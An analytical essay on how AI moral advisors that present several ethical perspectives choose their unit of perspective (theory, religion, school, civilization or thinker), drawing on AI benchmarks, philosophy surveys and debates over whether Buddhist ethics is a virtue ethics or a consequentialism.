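# What Counts as One Perspective When an AI Advisor Presents Ethical Traditions

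## What a multi-perspective AI advisor is and where the unit matters

An artificial moral advisor is a computer system that helps a person reason about a moral question but leaves the decision to them. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) distinguishes it from an artificial moral agent, which acts on its own judgment. Philosophers were proposing such advisors in the mid-2010s, before any software could hold a decent conversation about ethics. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have since made working versions possible.

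A multi-perspective advisor answers a moral question from several named ethical standpoints instead of one. A user who asks about lying to a dying relative might get a Kantian answer, a Buddhist answer and a Catholic answer, each under its own heading. Each entry is a perspective, and all the entries an advisor can present make up its roster. Running several models does not by itself make a system multi-perspective. Kim and Ahn's advisor combines five language models, but its parts are stages of reasoning (a first intuition, a check against principles, a rebalancing, an evaluation), and it produces one revised judgment.

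The three headings in the example are different kinds of things. Kantianism is a philosophical theory, Buddhism is a religion with several large branches, and Catholicism is one branch of a larger religion. The kind of thing a perspective is (theory, religion, school, civilization or thinker) is its unit, and somebody has to choose it before the advisor can answer anything. We can test the choice by asking whether I should eat the beef and crab a friend is serving me for dinner, since different units will divide the answers differently.

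### From one ideal adviser to several voices

The design that Kim and Ahn treat as foundational had a single voice. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) began from Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows every non-moral fact, holds them all in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth used this observer to explain what moral statements mean. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted software that comes close to it, with one large change. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas their advisor takes the user's own principles as input, so "you ought to do x" always means "if these are your principles, you ought to do x". In one of their examples, a user who cares about animals asks for a restaurant, and the software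 looks for one that serves only vegetarian dishes or only meat from non-intensive farms.

For the many users who cannot state their principles, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software ask questions and infer some rules, or that experts write ready-made versions. A Catholic expert would write one for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles apply, and a utilitarian philosopher would write one for utilitarians. The problem of the unit already appears in this early design, since one version represents a church and the other a theory. It does little harm there because each user picks one version, and nobody presents the versions side by side and counts them.

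In 2020 Lara and Deckers proposed an AI partner that questions the user instead of answering. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, write that it supplies facts, clarifies concepts, checks the logic of arguments, warns users about their own limitations and advises on how to carry out decisions, all without taking a moral side. By their account, Lara's follow-up, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), emphasizes neutrality even more. What counts as one perspective still matters somewhat for this assistant, even though a questioner with no position doesn't need a list of perspectives. The assistant also tests whether a judgment is ethically plausible by drawing on the history of debate in normative ethics, and whoever compiles that history decides which positions to include.

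### Volkman and Gabriels's library of mentors

Volkman and Gabriels reject both the single adviser and the neutral Socrates. They argue that people could check a machine that simply delivers right answers only if they already had those answers, which they do not. They cite experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose subjects heard about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, with contraception. Most subjects condemned it and then struggled to say why, and many kept to their verdict anyway. It is unclear whether a competent moral AI should approve, disapprove, or be as dumbfounded as the subjects were. People who hand their moral thinking to a machine also get out of practice, which leaves nobody able to notice its mistakes.

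They argue that advisors that leave the decision to the user face a dilemma. If the system only makes users more consistent with the values they already hold, it respects pluralism but improves them very little. If designers build in a substantive ethical view, the system helps users who already lean that way, and everyone else must either obey it or carry on as before. Modeling the advisor on a neutral Socrates does not avoid the dilemma, because the real Socrates was, they write, "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian" and argued from a point of view.

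Volkman and Gabriels instead propose a set of AI mentors, each with a point of view that comes from training in a concrete wisdom tradition. The design copies the way moral thinking has improved, through long argument among people who disagree, largely in books. It also follows the example of science, where researchers favor their own hypotheses and the community exposes their biases. The mentors talk with the user and potentially with one another, and the transcript becomes a kind of book, with the user as co-author and final editor. Builders can add mentors one at a time, for instance by training a language model on the complete works of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus and the commentaries on them. Volkman and Gabriels answer the complaint that competing voices make moral improvement harder by arguing that making things harder is the philosopher's proper role.

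They choose traditions partly because Stoicism, Buddhism and Aristotelianism treat the training of practical wisdom as the core of moral improvement, and a mentor is supposed to train. They also distrust thin theories, and quote Rosalind Hursthouse's remark that a normative theory "any clever adolescent can apply" must be inadequate. These are good reasons to want mentors with rich points of view, but weaker reasons to use traditions in particular, since a single thinker can have a rich point of view too. Their own list of possible mentors includes a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius. They also count as mentors two systems that other researchers had proposed, one Stoic and one built on John Rawls's principles of justice. They grant that whether conversation with any such mentor makes people reason better is an empirical question.

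They say almost nothing about where one tradition ends and the next begins. They write that there may be "competing modules from within a single wisdom tradition" but don't elaborate. A user could therefore hear from both a Stoic mentor and an Epictetus mentor, and the proposal doesn't settle whether that is one perspective or two. The comparison with a library explains why this did not trouble them. A library can hold two books on Stoicism without a problem because no reader counts its books to find out what most of humanity thinks, whereas an advisor that tells users "most traditions agree" is relying on a count.

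Seven years earlier, Klincewicz (2016) proposed a very different machine in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*. He was responding to a plan by Savulescu and Maslen in which the user gives each value on a list, such as legality or fairness, a weight between 0 and 1. His counterexample is John, a racist who sees a police officer abuse a Chinese person and does not report it. John can give fairness full weight and still do nothing, because he doesn't think the victim counts. Klincewicz therefore wants a machine that gives John arguments from Kantian, utilitarian or Rawlsian premises, "one of these or all of them at once", possibly using the theory closest to John's own outlook.

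The unit here is the normative theory, which supplies premises. The engine is meant to persuade, so it helps if Kantian and utilitarian arguments both lead to the conclusion that John's silence is wrong, and it matters little whether they count as two perspectives. Volkman and Gabriels, by contrast, need their mentors to differ, because otherwise the user learns nothing new from the second.

### The five candidate units

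- A normative theory is a general philosophical account of what makes acts right or wrong. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, is one of them. A part of *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, uses five such theories.
- A religion, such as Islam, is a lived tradition: a continuing community with texts, authorities, practices and internal arguments about how to live.
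- A school is a recognized line of interpretation within a religion or a philosophy. The Hanafi school of Sunni Islamic law is an example, and the Arabic word for a law school of this kind is madhhab.
- A civilization takes in the moral culture of a large region over centuries, usually across several religions. Chinese civilization includes Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought.
- A thinker is one person with a body of writings or sayings, such as Confucius.

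The five overlap. Epictetus is a thinker, Stoicism is his school, and both fall within the civilization of Greece and Rome. A builder could put all three on one roster.

### Where the unit enters a system

A working system shows where builders decide, knowingly or not, what counts as one perspective. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built a panel of AI personas that debate a medical dilemma and then vote. In the test case, an English health region has 32 ventilators for 58 eligible patients and must choose one of four allocation rules.

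The unit first matters in choosing which perspectives to include. Across two debates, Zohny used eight personas, six in each: a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist, a Catholic bioethicist, a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse and a legal arbiter. Four of these represent theories and one represents a church. The other three are defined by a cause or a profession and fit none of the five units. This mixture suits a hospital ethics committee, whose members come from different backgrounds, but it would work poorly for a survey of the world's moral traditions.

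The builder next chooses sources for each persona, whose file has one field for the frameworks behind it and another for key texts. The choice is fairly easy for a thinker, since the builder can load the collected works. A religion has far more text than anyone can use evenly, so builders tend to pick an anchor text, a single book or corpus that stands for the whole. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), for example, anchors Buddhism in the Dhammapada, a collection of verses attributed to the Buddha. This step can narrow the unit from a religion to one book without anyone deciding that it should, even though the roster still lists the religion.

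Zohny's files give each persona decision criteria, typical questions and a list of moves it must avoid, so much of the verdict is already in the file before the model writes the answer. A file with little detail causes a different problem. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a classroom system with care, deontological and pragmatic agents, reports that a bare instruction to adopt a deontological perspective often produced vague replies. The designers then gave each agent a character, making the deontologist a philosophy student with a background in political science, and the replies became more distinct. But this character is narrower than deontology, and a reader can no longer tell whether an opinion comes from the tradition or from the student's background.

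The perspectives may become even less distinct if the agents representing them discuss a question before answering. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical agents exchanged views for six rounds and became more accepting of moral rule-breaking than the same model on its own. This happened with six different models. The agents had no assigned traditions, so the result only suggests that panels with assigned traditions might shift too. Still, a builder who wants to know what each perspective holds has reason to collect separate answers before any discussion.

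The label on an answer is a claim about whose views the answer represents. Zohny's Catholic persona argues from the official teaching of the Catholic Church, so "Catholic Bioethicist" is a fair name for it. Labeling the same answer "Christianity" would attribute Catholic doctrine to Protestants and Orthodox Christians.

Last comes the report of agreement. Both of Zohny's panels voted four to two for the same rule, which ranks patients by prognosis and breaks ties with a weighted lottery. For the second debate Zohny had replaced the Catholic and the care ethicist with the deontologist and the legal arbiter. The nurse and the consequentialist then moved into the majority and the virtue ethicist moved out, so that only the disability-rights advocate belonged to it both times. "Four of six agree" would have been true of each panel and would have hidden nearly all of this. (Zohny ran each debate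 once, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so chance may account for part of the movement.)

Researchers have measures for how well a set of viewpoints represents people, and these depend on the unit as well. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines two. Let H be the viewpoints that people actually support and M the viewpoints a model presents:

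coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose H has eight viewpoints and the model presents five, four of them in H. Coverage is 4/8 and validity is 4/5. Now suppose someone splits one of the viewpoints the model missed into three schools. H grows to ten and coverage drops to 4/10, though the model's text hasn't changed. The survey also calls for removing duplicates, so that paraphrases of one position are not counted as several. This sensible step requires a rule for when two answers are the same position.

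### What the advisor is for

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask what goal an AI tool for moral deliberation should serve, which they call the goal problem. Existing tools serve different goals, and the best unit may depend on which goal a builder chooses.

One aim is to teach the user to reason. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) compare a friend who tells you it is raining with one who points at the window so that you can see for yourself. They want advisors to point users to the reasons, because people who merely defer do not become better moral agents. For this purpose, a perspective has to be well argued and differ from what the user already thinks, and it matters less whether it represents anybody. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' prototype presents only one perspective,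 a coherent view contrary to the user's, to help users get clearer about their own values.

Advising a believer is a different task. Giubilini and Savulescu's uncertain Catholic wants to know what Catholicism requires and doesn't need a survey of the alternatives. Kadous and colleagues score AI advice by the standard of the user's own tradition. The right unit is then whatever the believer follows, which may be much narrower than a religion.

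A third aim is to show the range of human opinion, which may not involve traditions at all. The benchmark in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts people into opinion clusters separately for each of its 60 questions. Two people can share a cluster on one question and be in different clusters on the next, so a perspective of this kind doesn't carry over between questions and has no texts. The clusters give a fair picture of who thinks what, but they would be of little use to the uncertain Catholic, who wants to know what the Church teaches rather than how many people agree with it.

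Someone who asks the dinner question may want practice in arguing, the ruling that binds them, or a sense of what other people would do. The wording is the same in each case, so whoever chose the advisor's list of perspectives had to guess which of these the person would want.

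## Normative theories as perspectives

Developers who want a short list of perspectives often start with philosophical theories, usually utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. A theory can be described in a paragraph of instructions and applied to any case, and nobody has to decide which church or council speaks for it.

### The three theories at dinner

Utilitarians add up wellbeing and count everyone's equally, so a utilitarian guest would list the options, estimate how each affects everyone, and pick the one with the most total wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham, who founded the theory in the eighteenth century, included animals because they can suffer. In the footnote where he said so, he also allowed people to eat them, arguing that animals do not dread the future and that slaughter is usually quicker than a natural death. Later utilitarians such as Peter Singer object mainly to how farms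 treat animals while they are alive. The crab probably counts too. A team led by Jonathan Birch reviewed the research for the British government in 2021 and found strong evidence that crabs are sentient.

One portion of beef may seem too small to matter. Shelly Kagan answered this in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a shop places a new order after every n portions it sells. A single purchase has a 1/n chance of triggering the order, and the order causes n portions' worth of harm:

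expected harm = (1/n) × (harm of n portions) = harm of one portion

When a friend serves meat at dinner, though, the friend has already bought it. Refusing helps animals only if it changes what the friend buys next time, and it may hurt the friend's feelings now. So a utilitarian who expects no change should probably eat the meat, while one who expects the friend to serve a meatless dinner next time has a case for refusing.

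Deontologists hold that duties and rights constrain what we may do, even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. In Immanuel Kant's version, we must act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow, and must never treat a person merely as a means. Kant thought we owe duties only to rational beings. He condemned cruelty to animals because it dulls the sympathy we need in dealing with people, but he allowed painless slaughter. A guest who follows Kant may eat the meal, and would be more troubled by lying about an allergy to avoid it.

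Virtue ethicists start from character. According to Rosalind Hursthouse, an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Gratitude to the host is a reason to eat, while compassion and temperance may be reasons not to, and the guest needs practical wisdom to decide between them. Two virtue ethicists could reach different answers here without either misapplying the theory.

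### Where the list of three came from

The standard list of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics is fairly recent. Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) also compared three methods, but they were egoism, intuitionism and utilitarianism. He discussed the virtues at length under intuitionism, as part of common-sense morality. In *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930), C. D. Broad divided theories into teleological ones, which derive rightness from the good an act brings about, and deontological ones, which do not. He warned that the pure types are limiting cases and that most actual theories are mixed. William Frankena taught Broad's division to a generation of students through his textbook *Ethics* (1963), and treated virtues largely as a complement to principles.

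Elizabeth Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) helped make virtue ethics the third option. It attacked both existing camps, gave consequentialism its name, and pointed readers back to Aristotle. In *Three Methods of Ethics* (1997), whose title recalls Sidgwick's, Marcia Baron defends Kantian ethics, Philip Pettit defends consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), and Michael Slote defends virtue ethics. Egoism, one of Sidgwick's methods, is no longer on the list. The list came out of about a century of debate within English-language philosophy, and nobody designed it to cover the world's moral thought.

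AI researchers adopted the three theories in stages. Early work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgment into machines, typically encoded a single theory, either deontological or utilitarian. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, the best-known dataset of the next period. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Each part sets a different kind of task. In the utilitarian part, a model ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person in them. In the deontology part, it judges, among other things, whether an excuse is reasonable, and in the virtue part, it matches behavior to character traits. Because the theories are never applied to the same question, the dataset can't be used to find out how the three differ on a case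 like the dinner.

### Five theories in MoReBench

The theory part of *MoReBench* (October 2025) comes closer to what an advisor does. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, and each theory is tied to a particular philosopher. Kantian deontology, Benthamite act utilitarianism and Aristotelian virtue ethics are standard choices. The other two draw on the idea of a social contract. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Under David Gauthier's contractarianism, the moral rules are those that rational, self-interested bargainers would accept.

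Fifty-three experts wrote the criteria for the benchmark as a whole. Thirty-four had doctorates, and the rest had lower degrees and professional experience related to moral philosophy. Twenty-nine came from the United States, nine from Britain and six from Canada, and none from Africa, the Middle East or China. For each scenario an expert listed at least 20 things a good response should or should not contain, with weights from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed the list. In the theory part, the writers had to reason strictly within a supplied definition of the theory. The score is the share of the total weight that a model gets right:

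score = 100 × (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

With criteria weighted +3, +2 and −3, a response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third scores 100 × (3 + 3)/8 = 75. A language model checks the response against each criterion. In a trial on 7,176 judgments, the model agreed with a human expert slightly better than a second expert did.

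The researchers tested 14 models: three each from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and two each from Claude, gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3. All date from 2025, so the scores describe an older generation. They graded the models' final answers separately from their reasoning traces, which are the text a model produces before it answers.

| Theory | Mean score, reasoning trace | Mean score, final answer |
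|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

On the traces, the Kantian and utilitarian scores are significantly higher than the Aristotelian and Gauthierian ones. *MoReBench* suggests that models read more about the first two theories, or that training on human preferences favors them. Since each theory has its own scenarios and criteria, some of the gap may also reflect stricter criteria or harder scenarios. The traces are also an inconsistent measure, because for closed models they are usually generated summaries of hidden reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 on Aristotelian traces and 74.6 on Aristotelian answers. Users read only the answers, where virtue ethics scores about four points below Kantian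 ethics, compared with about eight on the traces.

A high score shows that a model can reason within a theory from a definition, but not that the theories are distinct perspectives, since a model could score well on all five and recommend the same act every time. The definitions are also modern composites under old names, and their wording can affect the advice more than a user would guess. One of the benchmark's general scenarios is close to our dinner. A friend has cooked an unappealing meal out of affection, and the user wonders whether to force it down. If the meal were beef and crab, a model that took the "Benthamite" definition literally would count "each person's welfare" equally and leave out the cow, whose welfare Bentham would have counted. The "Aristotelian" definition gives the guest a reason to refuse the meal by including compassion, which is not on Aristotle's own list of virtues.

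### Systems that classify or deliberate by theory

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, built a classifier that identifies the ethical theory behind the reasoning in a moral story. They divide consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics into five sub-theories each. Each story gets a score for each of the three broad theories, and the scores sum to 1. The classifier combines these scores with features of the text to choose one of the 15 sub-theories. It chose correctly 88.9% of the time.

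The classifier's mistakes are relevant to what counts as one perspective. It had the most trouble telling Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics apart, and it mixed up act utilitarianism with preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. It never confused divine command theory with anything else. Most confusions stayed within one of the three broad families, which looks like evidence that the families are real.

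That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study assumed the families from the start. A language model assigned the three family scores, and where the team could not find enough real cases, they had a model write new ones from a description of the sub-theory. The test was also small. All the reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 test cases, or about six per sub-theory. If so, the classifier got only three fewer cases right without the family scores.

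Other builders classify some theories differently than this taxonomy does. Aijaz and colleagues put contractualism under deontology, while *MoReBench* lists it separately. They put care ethics under virtue ethics, while Zohny's ventilator panel had a persona for each. They also classify egoism, one of Sidgwick's three methods, as a kind of consequentialism.

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a system, not yet built, that would combine several ethical theories in each decision. He objects that earlier machine-ethics systems include several theories but apply only one to each decision. In his example, a care robot faces a confused patient who is resisting treatment he needs. A consequentialist would sedate him, a deontologist would worry about his autonomy, and a virtue ethicist would want to keep his trust. Yaacov's robot gives him minimal sedation, guides him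 gently and reassures him, a response that none of the three proposed alone.

A dinner guest could reason the same way, eating the meal this once and telling the friend about their doubts later. In such a system, theories contribute considerations to one deliberation, and how many of them agree matters little. By contrast, Yaacov describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that scores each action from five fixed perspectives and combines the scores, so the way theories are divided directly affects the result.

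### Splits within each theory

Utilitarians disagree about what to evaluate. An act utilitarian evaluates the consequences of the guest's choice at this dinner. A rule utilitarian asks which rules would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them, and then follows those rules. A rule against eating factory-farmed beef could well be among them, in which case the guest should refuse the beef even if refusing tonight changes nothing.

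Some philosophers doubt that act and rule utilitarianism differ. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that if rules may contain any exception that improves the outcome, the best rule recommends the same acts as act utilitarianism. Brad Hooker replied in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that rules have to be taught, and people can learn only fairly simple ones. The best rules therefore stay simple and sometimes require an act that is not the best available. If Hooker is right, "utilitarianism" can cover two opposite answers to the dinner question.

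The Kantian split is sharper. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard keeps much of Kant's framework but rejects his conclusion about animals. She argues that when I pursue something good for me, I treat it as worth pursuing and expect others to respect that. But many of the things I value, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, are good for me as an animal and not because I can reason. By claiming that they matter, I commit myself to the view that the good of any creature matters if things can go well or badly for it. She concludes that animals are ends in themselves and that we should not kill them for food. A critic can reply that the commitment extends only to beings who can make such claims on one another, which is roughly where Kant drew the line. Whichever side is right, the user cannot work out from the label "Kantian" alone whether the guest may eat the beef.

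Virtue ethicists also disagree about animals. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that animals exist for the sake of humans. Hursthouse, applying virtue ethics to animals in 2006, argued that the practices behind cheap meat are cruel and that a virtuous person would not want to take part in them. In all three traditions, the answer depends heavily on whether and how the animals count, which the theory's name doesn't specify.

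### Is virtue ethics a category?

Martha Nussbaum raised a more basic objection in *Virtue Ethics: A Misleading Category?* (1999). She argued that an interest in virtue cannot separate virtue ethics from Kantianism and utilitarianism, because Kant wrote a Doctrine of Virtue and the great utilitarians wrote about character too. She granted that the philosophers called virtue ethicists all care about motives, emotions and the whole course of a life as well as single choices, but a Kantian or a utilitarian can also care about all of this.

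Beyond that common ground, Nussbaum finds two groups who disagree about the role of reason. One group mainly opposes utilitarianism. Its members think there are many goods that no single scale can measure, and they want reason to play a larger part in ethics, including in shaping our emotions. The other group mainly opposes Kant. Its members think philosophers have overrated reason, and they want more room for sentiment and attachment. She recommends dropping the category and naming the actual positions, such as neo-Aristotelian or neo-Humean.

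The usual reply, given by Gary Watson and Hursthouse among others, is that every theory can have an account of virtue, but virtue ethics takes virtue as basic and explains right action through it. A utilitarian defines virtues as traits with good effects, and a Kantian defines them as traits that help us do our duty. This reply does identify a distinct theory, but one that covers fewer philosophers than the label suggests, because many of the anti-Kantians in Nussbaum's second group distrust systematic theory altogether and never offered virtue as a foundation for one. The label "Aristotelian" in *MoReBench* is better on this point than a bare "virtue ethicist", who could come from either of Nussbaum's groups. The two groups would give the dinner guest quite different advice about whether to trust a feeling of disgust.

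### Turning every theory into consequentialism

An argument known as consequentializing could reduce all the ethical theories an advisor might present to a single perspective. James Dreier set it out in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore developed it in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). The method is to take whatever a rival to consequentialism treats as making acts right or wrong, build it into a ranking of outcomes, and then require each agent to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available.

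Suppose a killer will murder five people unless I murder one. A utilitarian who counts only deaths would have me kill the one, and a deontologist would have me refuse. We can restate the deontologist's view by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. I rank the outcome in which I murder one person below the outcome in which someone else murders five, so if I choose the best outcome by my own ranking, I refuse. Portmore argues that we can restate any plausible theory this way. The Kantian dinner guest, for example, ranks evenings on which they lie to the friend below evenings on which they don't.

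Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that if any ranking will do, calling a theory consequentialist no longer excludes anything. One of his requirements is that all agents share the same ranking, and the deontologist's restated theory fails it. Mark Schroeder objected in 2007 that "good relative to me" is not a notion we ordinarily have. Consequentialism is attractive because it seems hard to object to someone's doing what is best, and that appeal does not obviously carry over to what is best-relative-to-me. A ranking that reproduces the deontologist's refusal also leaves out their reason for it, which is what they owe the victim.

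I think the argument matters less for a roster of perspectives than it first seems to. Consequentializing puts utilitarianism and deontology into the same format, but they still disagree about whether to kill one person to save several, so a user who hears both still hears two answers. The argument does make "consequentialist" a less useful label than "utilitarian", because knowing that a perspective is consequentialist may reveal very little about its verdicts.

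### How well a theory predicts a philosopher's verdicts

If theories are good units, we should be able to predict much about a person's judgments on cases from the theory they accept. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey that offers a way to check this. The 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers, nearly all in departments where people publish in English, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could choose more than one theory. Virtue ethics drew 37.0%, deontology 32.1% and consequentialism 30.6%, but only 25.0%, 19.7% and 21.4%, respectively, chose that theory alone. About 15% combined theories, so even professional philosophers do not always choose just one.

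The survey included two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one; 63.4% would switch. In the second, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge onto the track, and 22.0% would push. Consequentialists ought to favor pushing, at least if nothing else is at stake. PhilPapers' *Footbridge*, the results page for that case, reports that 230 of the 482 philosophers who accept consequentialism would push (48%), compared with 115 of the 845 who do not (14%).

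So the theory does predict the verdict, and by the standards of this survey it predicts it well. The correlation is 0.42, among the stronger ones Bourget and Chalmers found. But squaring it gives about 0.18, which means that accepting consequentialism accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in answers about pushing. And just over half of the consequentialists did not choose the act that an advisor would list under their name. (Some may have thought of side effects, or hold a version of the theory that forbids pushing.)

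The order of the questions mattered too. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% would switch the trolley if they saw the switch case first, and 67% if they saw the footbridge case first. Part of what looks like a theory's verdict may therefore depend on which case a person saw first.

On eating animals, 48.0% of the philosophers thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 44.9% leaned toward vegetarianism or veganism. Among specialists in normative ethics, 48.7% leaned toward vegetarianism or veganism. Both camps are larger than the following of any single theory, so each must include people from more than one. Bourget and Chalmers also grouped answers by how strongly they correlate. Virtue ethics was near the trolley and footbridge answers, and approval of meat-eating was near human-centered environmental ethics and support for capital punishment. The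 groupings are loose and depend on which questions the survey included, but they fit the disagreements between Kant and Korsgaard and between Aristotle and Hursthouse. An advisor that presents a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist on the beef and crab should therefore say what each one assumes about cows and crabs.

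## Where theory labels misdescribe lived traditions

Builders also use the three theories to describe religions and older schools of thought. Aijaz and colleagues, for instance, list Confucian ethics as a kind of virtue ethics, next to Aristotle's. Classifying a tradition this way means translating something people have lived by for centuries into a theory with a label and a principle.

### How a tradition becomes a theory

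A translator can work from a tradition's texts, the people with authority to interpret them, and what its followers do. Most philosophers work mainly from the texts. They collect passages that explain why some acts are right and others wrong, look for the theory that fits those passages best, and write down a principle that a follower would supposedly accept.

A tradition can be hard to label because several theories may fit it. In the 2022 textbook *Buddhist Ethics*, Keown finds that each of the three standard theories fits part of Buddhism. Lay Buddhists undertake five precepts, against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and drunkenness, and these look like a deontologist's duties. The doctrine of karma, by which good acts bring happiness and bad acts bring suffering, in this life or a later one, sounds utilitarian. The Eightfold Path, a lifelong training in conduct, meditation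 and wisdom, resembles virtue ethics. Buddhism is not unusual in this, since Christianity also combines commandments, the hope of heaven, and the virtues of faith, hope and charity.

Keown borrows Shelly Kagan's distinction between factors and foundations. Factors are the things that count for or against an act, such as honesty or harm, and a foundation explains why they count. A consequentialist can treat honesty as a factor and explain its importance by its good results. So a translator who has listed the rules, virtues and consequences in a body of texts has found only the factors, and must still work out which of them explains the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*, Buddhist authors don't often take up that question.

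The translator also discards authorities, since anyone can apply a principle, and the commitments that make a rule binding on one person and not on another. Buddhist monks vow not to eat after noon, so a monk who eats then has done wrong, but a layperson who never took the vow has not. The question "Is it wrong to eat after noon?" therefore has no Buddhist answer until we know who is eating. Sanskrit, Pāli and Tibetan also have no exact word for "ethics". The usual candidate, *śīla*, is closer to moral discipline, the settled disposition to keep rules one has undertaken.

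### Keown, Goodman and Hallisey on Buddhism

Keown proposed the virtue reading in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992), mainly for Theravāda, the Buddhism of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. Aristotle held that the aim of life is *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, and that exercising the virtues is a large part of it. Keown argues that nirvana, the end of greed, hatred and delusion, has the same role in Buddhism. On this reading, the qualities Buddhists develop along the path are part of the goal as well as ways of reaching it.

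Much of Keown's evidence in *Karma, Character, and Consequentialism* (1996) concerns intention, which the Buddha identified with karma. In one story, contaminated food kills the Buddha, but the man who gave it to him still gains merit because he meant to be generous. Keown also cites a comparison from the early texts, in which a little salt makes a cup of water undrinkable but has no effect on the Ganges. Likewise, one lapse does far less damage to a good person than to a habitual wrongdoer. He infers that karma works largely by changing the character of the person who acts. He grants that Buddhists believe acts have consequences, but consequentialists hold the stronger belief that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong.

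Charles Goodman defends a consequentialist reading in *Consequences of Compassion* (2009), and it also has support in Buddhist texts. The Buddha tells his son Rāhula not to do anything that would bring affliction on himself, on others, or on both. Śāntideva, an Indian monk of about the eighth century, is more explicit about the duties of a bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to become a Buddha in order to help all beings. He says a bodhisattva fails by neglecting even for a moment to work against the present and future suffering of every sentient being, or by not causing a small pain when it would prevent a great one. This is very close to classical utilitarianism, especially as Śāntideva sets no condition on how the benefits are distributed. He argues that since there is no lasting self, as Buddhists hold, no suffering really belongs to anyone, so I have no reason to prevent mine before yours.

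Goodman's own version counts both virtue and happiness as part of wellbeing, so he can accept most of the passages about character that Keown relies on. He has more difficulty with killing, because many Buddhists, especially in Theravāda, oppose it much more strictly than a utilitarian could. Michael Barnhart has pointed out that even if Śāntideva was a utilitarian, it doesn't follow that Buddhism is utilitarian. *The Dalai Lama and the Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (Vélez de Cea, 2013) gives this point some support. It takes the test that Goodman uses to classify the ethics of Mahāyāna, Śāntideva's branch of Buddhism, applies it to the Dalai Lama, and classifies his ethics as a pluralistic virtue ethics.

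More quotations may not settle whether Buddhist ethics is a form of virtue ethics or consequentialism, because of the doctrine of karma. On the traditional view, acts meant to help others bring happiness to the person who does them, and acts meant to harm others bring misery. The act that is best for my own progress is then nearly always best for everyone. A virtue ethicist and a consequentialist who both believe in karma will recommend almost the same things, so we can't infer the underlying theory from what Buddhist texts recommend. We would need a passage in which my own progress conflicts with the good of everyone, and the doctrine implies that this rarely happens.

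Charles Hallisey thinks it is a mistake to look for a single moral theory in Buddhist ethics. In a 1996 article that Patheos' *Contemporary Work and Debates* quotes at length, he uses canonical texts, commentaries and a medieval Sri Lankan story about a king to argue that Buddhists "availed themselves of and argued over a variety of moral theories". He also suggests that they may have had no theory and instead practiced ethical particularism, judging each case by whatever mattered in it. Maria Heim later criticized Keown on similar grounds. She wrote that his book omits East Asian Buddhism and assumes without argument that very diverse Buddhist traditions share one moral system.

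Kevin Schilbrack replied a year after Hallisey's article appeared. In *Theravāda Ethics*, he points out that Hallisey describes particularism both as including many theories and as having none, and argues that the general features of Buddhist ethics are still worth studying. Keown (2013), in *Some Problems with Particularism*, argues that the textual evidence for particularism is also consistent with a single underlying theory. He adds in his textbook that many Theravādins regard certain acts as contrary to *Dhamma*, the moral order of the universe, whatever the circumstances. In practice, particularism gives an advisor very little guidance when two Buddhist values conflict.

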